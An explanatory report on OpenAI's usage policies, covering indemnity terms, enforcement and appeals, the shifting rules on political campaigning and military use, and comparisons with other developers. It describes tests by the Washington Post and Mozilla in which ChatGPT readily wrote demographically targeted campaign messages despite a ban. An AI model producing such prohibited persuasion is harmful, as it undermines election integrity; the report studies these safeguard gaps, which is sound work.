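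OpenAI's March 2023 terms allowed it to suspend anyone who did not comply with them, or whose use it suspected might expose it to liability. The terms did not promise a warning first. OpenAI could also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately on notice for a serious breach of the usage requirements. From August, it promised business customers that it would make reasonable efforts to notify them and let them resolve a problem before it suspended them.

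### Whether the risk falls on the right people

AI companies commonly use contracts that pass risk to users. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, law professors Newman and Sawicki (2026) studied the terms of 86 products, including ChatGPT. They drew the sample from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow, leaving out products that did not rely mainly on public terms. Research assistants collected the documents between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set by hand, and the professors resolved any differences.

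In a study of 86 products, 75 required users to indemnify the provider. For 64 of those, a breach of the terms was enough to trigger the duty. Only two products, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised ordinary users any indemnity against copyright claims over output. Some results were more favourable to users. Most of the terms let users own whatever copyright arose in the output, and mandatory arbitration was less common than in an earlier study of online contracts in other industries.

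Newman and Sawicki argue that these contracts turn users into "copyright crumple zones", who absorb the losses from disputes between AI companies and copyright owners. A user cannot reliably predict what a prompt will produce, and may not recognize that the result infringes someone's copyright. If a jury awarded $300,000 against a provider over ten infringing outputs, the provider could demand the money from the user who had prompted them. Newman and Sawicki also criticize the impression left by OpenAI's "Copyright Shield", a promise in November 2023 to cover copyright claims against its customers. The promise attracted favourable headlines but protects only enterprise and API customers.

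Newman and Sawicki acknowledge that suing customers would be bad for business, but they respond that the record industry sued individual file-sharers anyway. They add that if an AI company went bankrupt, the trustee managing its assets might have a duty to pursue its former users. These arguments rest on analogy and on what the contracts permit, so they establish that users could be liable for large sums without showing that providers are likely to seek payment.

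There is a good case for giving developers some of the responsibility, because they know which product they are building. Markov and colleagues and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* both use the sentence "I will kill you" to show that harm depends on context. The sentence may be fine in a story but not in a chatbot for children. The report also relies on developers to keep people from trusting the model too much, and advises them to explain its limitations and avoid implying that it is human. OpenAI could not do all this itself, since applications produced far more text than its staff could read.

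This argument from knowledge of the audience justifies making developers choose a suitable audience, add warnings and deal with abusive users. It is weaker when applied to the model's text, because developers did not train the model and have little control over how it works. As Newman and Sawicki point out, liability for copying can depend on technical details that only the provider controls, such as how long the system stores a user's input. OpenAI's November 2023 terms divided the risk more sensibly, at least for intellectual property, because OpenAI took on more of the risk from its model and developers kept the risk from their own products. The argument does not apply to individual ChatGPT users. It is fair to hold them responsible for what they ask and how they use the output, but they are poorly placed to insure OpenAI against what its model writes.

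### What happened to users in practice

OpenAI's contracts set out what it could do to a customer, but not how many people it warned, suspended or banned, or whether it ever made a user pay under the indemnity. Newman and Sawicki also cite a study in which Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that AI companies' restrictions on use will not effectively control what people do with powerful models.

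Users also need to know why a company has penalized them and how to challenge the decision. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scored AI developers on what they disclosed, had a separate indicator for each. A developer could earn the point on justifications by admitting that it gave none, so a good score did not mean that it treated users fairly. Under OpenAI's current usage policies, users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake, but the policies do not include figures on how often appeals succeed.

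*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) criticizes the system from a user's perspective. It reports that a first prompt to DALL·E immediately triggered an automated warning, and it cites Reddit posts indicating that OpenAI also suspended accounts automatically. It objects that the company imposed very broad bans without justifying them and encouraged users to report one another. One person's experience and a collection of forum posts cannot establish how often OpenAI made mistakes. The critic expected that any sustained attempt to test the policy's limits would end in a ban, which would make the frequency of mistakes hard to measure. OpenAI now lists "unsolicited safety testing" among its prohibited uses, so outside researchers who probe its safeguards without permission risk losing access.

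## How the rules on politics and the military were enforced and criticised

Outsiders have had no enforcement figures from OpenAI, so they have relied on reporters and researchers who tested particular rules or asked the company about them. Much of this scrutiny focused on the rules on political campaigning and military use. OpenAI narrowed its ban on campaign content in March 2023 and deleted its explicit ban on military use in January 2024. After each change, people outside the company complained that its position had become harder to understand.

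### From all campaign content to "scaled use"

In November 2021, OpenAI prohibited content "attempting to influence the political process or to be used for campaigning purposes". Read literally, the rule covered both a school board candidate's leaflet and a foreign propaganda operation. A developer in the forum thread *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products* recalled that earlier rules had specifically prohibited fundraising emails. In February 2023, OpenAI shortened the rule to "Political campaigning or lobbying", without explaining either term.

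The March 2023 rewrite replaced this general ban with a more specific one. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, the new ban covered producing high volumes of campaign material, aiming it at particular demographic groups, and building chatbots that gave out campaign information or engaged in advocacy or lobbying. OpenAI made an exception for "grassroots advocacy campaigns".

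Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, explained the change in an August 2023 Washington Post article, reposted as *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads*. OpenAI had regarded politics as an area of heightened risk and had not wanted "to wade into those waters", which led to a policy that Malfacini called "exceedingly broad". After reviewing ChatGPT's political risks, the company decided to prohibit "scaled uses" for campaigning or lobbying. A candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a stump speech, but not to write 100,000 different messages to email to 100,000 voters. Political groups could build a chatbot that encouraged people to vote, but nobody could build one that represented a candidate.

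It made sense to focus on scale because ChatGPT saves a speechwriter some time but could let a campaign write a separate letter to every voter, which no campaign could previously afford. Narrow targeting also makes falsehoods harder to expose. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Post that nobody else has "any visibility" into an advertisement shown to only a thousand people.

The forum thread quotes a New York Times report that OpenAI added the ban on "generating high volumes of campaign materials" after the newspaper contacted the company. The developer who started the thread pointed out that OpenAI's separate sharing and publication policy still disallowed publishing content related to political campaigns. A speechwriter who followed the new usage policy could therefore still break the sharing and publication policy by publishing the speech.

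### FiscalNote

In May 2023, Semafor reported the first known case of OpenAI policing how a customer advertised its technology. FiscalNote, a Washington company that supplies data to lobbyists and policy advocates, had said in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to increase productivity in "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry". OpenAI told FiscalNote that it could not advertise using ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote removed the passage and added an editor's note limiting ChatGPT to "grassroots advocacy campaigns". The company said it had never intended to break the rules and had deleted the text to "ensure clarity".

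The dispute arose from FiscalNote's description of two closely linked products. VoterVoice helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. SmartCheck used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, for example by assessing subject lines and the number of links. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck. The distinction between the products follows the rule's wording, but it is narrow, since better subject lines also make mass mailings more effective.

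The case shows that OpenAI would enforce the rule against a company that publicly announced a prohibited use, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI could find customers who did not disclose such a use. OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that appeared related to elections or lobbying. Unlike most mainstream social media platforms, it did not yet publish regular reports on how often it caught violators.

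Lobbyists had good reason to want the prohibited service. Semafor cited an experiment in which Cornell University researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by people and some by AI, to over 7,000 state legislators. The legislators were "only slightly less likely" to answer the AI-written ones.

### The Washington Post and Mozilla tests

For its August 2023 article, the Post asked ChatGPT for a message urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump. ChatGPT replied almost instantly that Trump's policies would "prioritize economic growth, job creation, and a safe environment for your family". When the Post asked it to persuade a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden, it listed ten policies that might appeal to young voters, including student loan relief.

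Malfacini had told the Post in June that these messages broke OpenAI's rules and that the company was exploring tools to detect such use. More than two months later, ChatGPT still produced them.

The prompts also showed that OpenAI's account of the rule did not match the rule itself. Each prompt asked for a single message, which was hardly the "scaled" use that Malfacini described, but each targeted a demographic group, which the policy separately prohibited. OpenAI had told Semafor that its classifier looked for large volumes of text, so it might have missed these prompts even if it worked perfectly.

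Malfacini said the "nuanced" rules were difficult to enforce because OpenAI did not want to accidentally block legitimate text, such as campaign materials for disease prevention or marketing for small businesses. Any filter that reacts to the word "campaign" or to a target audience has this problem. It applies less to the Post's prompts, which named a presidential candidate and asked for votes, but refusing all such prompts would still have affected a teacher who wanted sample propaganda for a lesson.

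Mozilla (2024) ran a similar experiment on 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published a post on its approach to elections. Jesse McCrosky, an independent researcher working with Mozilla, used an ordinary paid ChatGPT account to produce personalized advertisements about the US election in perhaps five minutes, without special tricks. The policy by then prohibited campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". McCrosky concluded that OpenAI had probably not trained or instructed ChatGPT to refuse such requests, but said moderators might still review them afterwards. OpenAI had not responded when Mozilla published the results.

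A few prompts can show that ChatGPT would write prohibited messages for an ordinary user, but not how often it refused, since its answer may change from day to day or with slight changes in the wording of a request. A better test would repeat many prompts and include harmless ones, to measure how much legitimate text a stricter filter would block. Neither test measured how OpenAI treated actual campaigns, and a reporter who asks for a few messages doesn't resemble a firm that produces 100,000. Still, ChatGPT wrote prohibited messages in both tests, which were almost five months apart, so a brief technical lapse is an unlikely explanation.

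### The campaign rule in 2026

OpenAI's policies now prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", but no longer include the examples given in 2023. A separate help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. The restrictions apply to all users, including those who don't work for a campaign.

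The table compares this guidance with the rules and examples of 2023.

| Use | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a speech that a person will deliver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing individual messages to thousands of voters | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Writing campaign material for one demographic group | Prohibited | Prohibited if for distribution, even if a person reviews it |
| Running a chatbot that represents a candidate | Prohibited | Prohibited |
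| Running a chatbot that encourages turnout | Allowed | Prohibited if it is a public-facing campaign chatbot |
| Choosing which voters receive which message | No published example | Prohibited |

The guidance is stricter than Malfacini's explanation in some respects. Campaigns may use ChatGPT to analyse data, summarise polls and write internal memos, but they may not connect campaign messages to outside distribution tools. A charity's nonpartisan turnout chatbot could still fall outside the ban, because OpenAI defines campaigning as advocacy for or against someone or something on the ballot.

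OpenAI's reasons have also changed. In the January 2024 post that Mozilla quoted, the company said it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. It now says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This new reason does not depend on how persuasive the models are, so better evidence on persuasion alone would not be enough to decide when OpenAI should lift the ban.

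Campaign staff can apply the new guidance more easily, but OpenAI may struggle to enforce it because the same prompt and answer could be permitted or prohibited depending on how the text will be used. For example, the message to suburban women that the Post requested is permitted as a draft of remarks if a candidate will read it aloud at a meeting, but prohibited as a segmented message if a campaign will email it to a list of suburban women. OpenAI may notice when a developer connects a model to a mailing service, but a user can copy the text out of ChatGPT and send it with other software.

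### The ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI's rules on military use went in the other direction, from a specific ban to a general principle. The changelog does not record when OpenAI first banned military use explicitly. The November 2021 content categories did not mention it, although the November 2022 ban on products for harmful industries might have covered some arms makers. A copy of the February 2023 list contains only the heading "Activity that has high risk of physical harm". By March 2023, OpenAI had listed military uses under that heading, so the explicit ban was in force for at least nine months.

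OpenAI may not have strictly enforced its ban on military use. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* that in 2023 the company would not tell the publication whether it would enforce the ban, despite growing interest from the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies. The Intercept also found custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform that suggested US military staff were already using the technology to speed up paperwork.

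On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" in a wider rewrite of its policies. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions. The changelog in OpenAI's current policies describes the new policies only as clearer and more specific to each service, and does not mention that the military ban was removed.

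OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". Felix declined to say whether that principle ruled out all military use, but said it prohibited anyone, including armed forces, from using the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

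The second explanation is more convincing. "Military and warfare" was already short and easy to understand, so OpenAI did not need to delete it to make the policy more readable, but the phrase was an obstacle to working with a defence agency. Two years later, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a much larger Pentagon project. It cited the DARPA collaboration as existing work and linked to a DARPA notice from 2023, which suggests the collaboration had begun while the ban was still in force.

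### The objections, and what happened next

Three experts criticised the change in The Intercept's report. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, thought OpenAI had put compliance with the law ahead of safety, since weapons development and warfare are often lawful. Khlaaf, whose 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers flagged the risks of military use, argued that biased and inaccurate language models would make military operations less precise and increase civilian casualties.

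Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the timing of the change, given the use of AI systems in targeting civilians in Gaza. Myers West also called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected that the narrower reference to weapons would leave room for military infrastructure such as command and control. Suchman considered it disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting system while denying any part in developing or using its weapons.

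Khlaaf's prediction about casualties was about uses that OpenAI had not announced, and The Intercept itself noted that ChatGPT could not fly a drone or fire a missile. But Khlaaf and Suchman were largely right about the direction of the policy. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 3 million civilian and military users. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing.

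OpenAI also agreed in 2026 to supply models for classified work. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract language is less absolute. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the limit on independently directing autonomous weapons applies "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the government relaxed those requirements, this clause alone would restrict less. Two years earlier, Khlaaf had raised much the same concern about relying on legality. OpenAI argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, and criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies.

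### Approval for national security work

OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The version in force since 20 November 2026 adds law enforcement. It still prohibits weapons development, procurement and use, but OpenAI can now exempt specific partners case by case after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards.

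OpenAI bases the approvals on its principles for national security partnerships. These principles do not categorically exclude offensive military operations or help with choosing targets, but systems that automate much of the targeting process require closer scrutiny. OpenAI will not support systems that remove appropriate human judgment over the use of force. People need not approve every action a system takes, but they must make informed decisions about the type of target and about where and when the system may operate.

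This explains OpenAI's position in far more detail than "Don't harm others", and it openly permits work that the 2023 wording appeared to forbid. Much still depends on how OpenAI interprets "appropriate". The company says its decisions will build up like case law and make the principles clearer over time. However, it promises to share those precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, and makes no similar promise to the public. Outsiders may therefore be unable to see how OpenAI applies the principles.

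### Were the rules too vague?

Critics had a stronger case against the military rule of January 2024 than against the political rule of March 2023. The principle against harming others was easy to remember, but a defence contractor could not tell from it whether OpenAI would allow software that planned ammunition deliveries. Felix would not say whether the principle covered all military use, which confirmed that the wording left the matter open.

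The older ban on "military and warfare" was broad, but it gave the contractor a fairly clear answer. The original political ban was also broad and fairly clear, and its main fault was that it prohibited too much harmless work. OpenAI's narrower political rules allowed more of that work, but the company then had to distinguish a speech from a mass email and a grassroots campaign from a lobbying operation. The Post and Mozilla tests suggest that its technical safeguards did not adequately enforce those distinctions.

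OpenAI changed its rules on both politics and the military, and it had legitimate reasons to do so as it learned how people used its products. It could have avoided much of the suspicion by recording both changes properly in its changelog.

### How OpenAI compared with other developers

OpenAI prohibited more uses than most of its competitors. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and identified 127 distinct prohibited uses. OpenAI's policy listed 46 of them, the same number as Cohere's and fewer than Anthropic's 69. Developers with closed models, such as OpenAI, prohibited an average of 20.

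Only nine of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited political content, and Amazon, Google and Meta were not among them. Seven prohibited content related to weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI were the only companies in both groups. So a campaign that OpenAI turned away could go to a large competitor without breaking an explicit rule on politics. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard, told the Post in 2023 that so many language models were appearing that no single company's policies could govern AI in elections.

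These counts measure wording, and Klyman cautions that a longer list is not necessarily a stronger policy. A general ban on illegal content can cover a use that the list doesn't name, and a company can privately negotiate different terms with a large customer. Klyman also argues that developers invest less in teaching models to refuse requests that few companies prohibit. That would help explain why ChatGPT readily wrote campaign messages but refused many other prohibited requests.

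Klyman found little public information about enforcement anywhere in the industry. Of 14 developers covered by transparency reports in 2024, ten gave some general details of how they enforced their policies, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users a justification. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman saw little sign that companies would volunteer figures, and suggested that researchers could instead survey users or ask them to donate chat logs.
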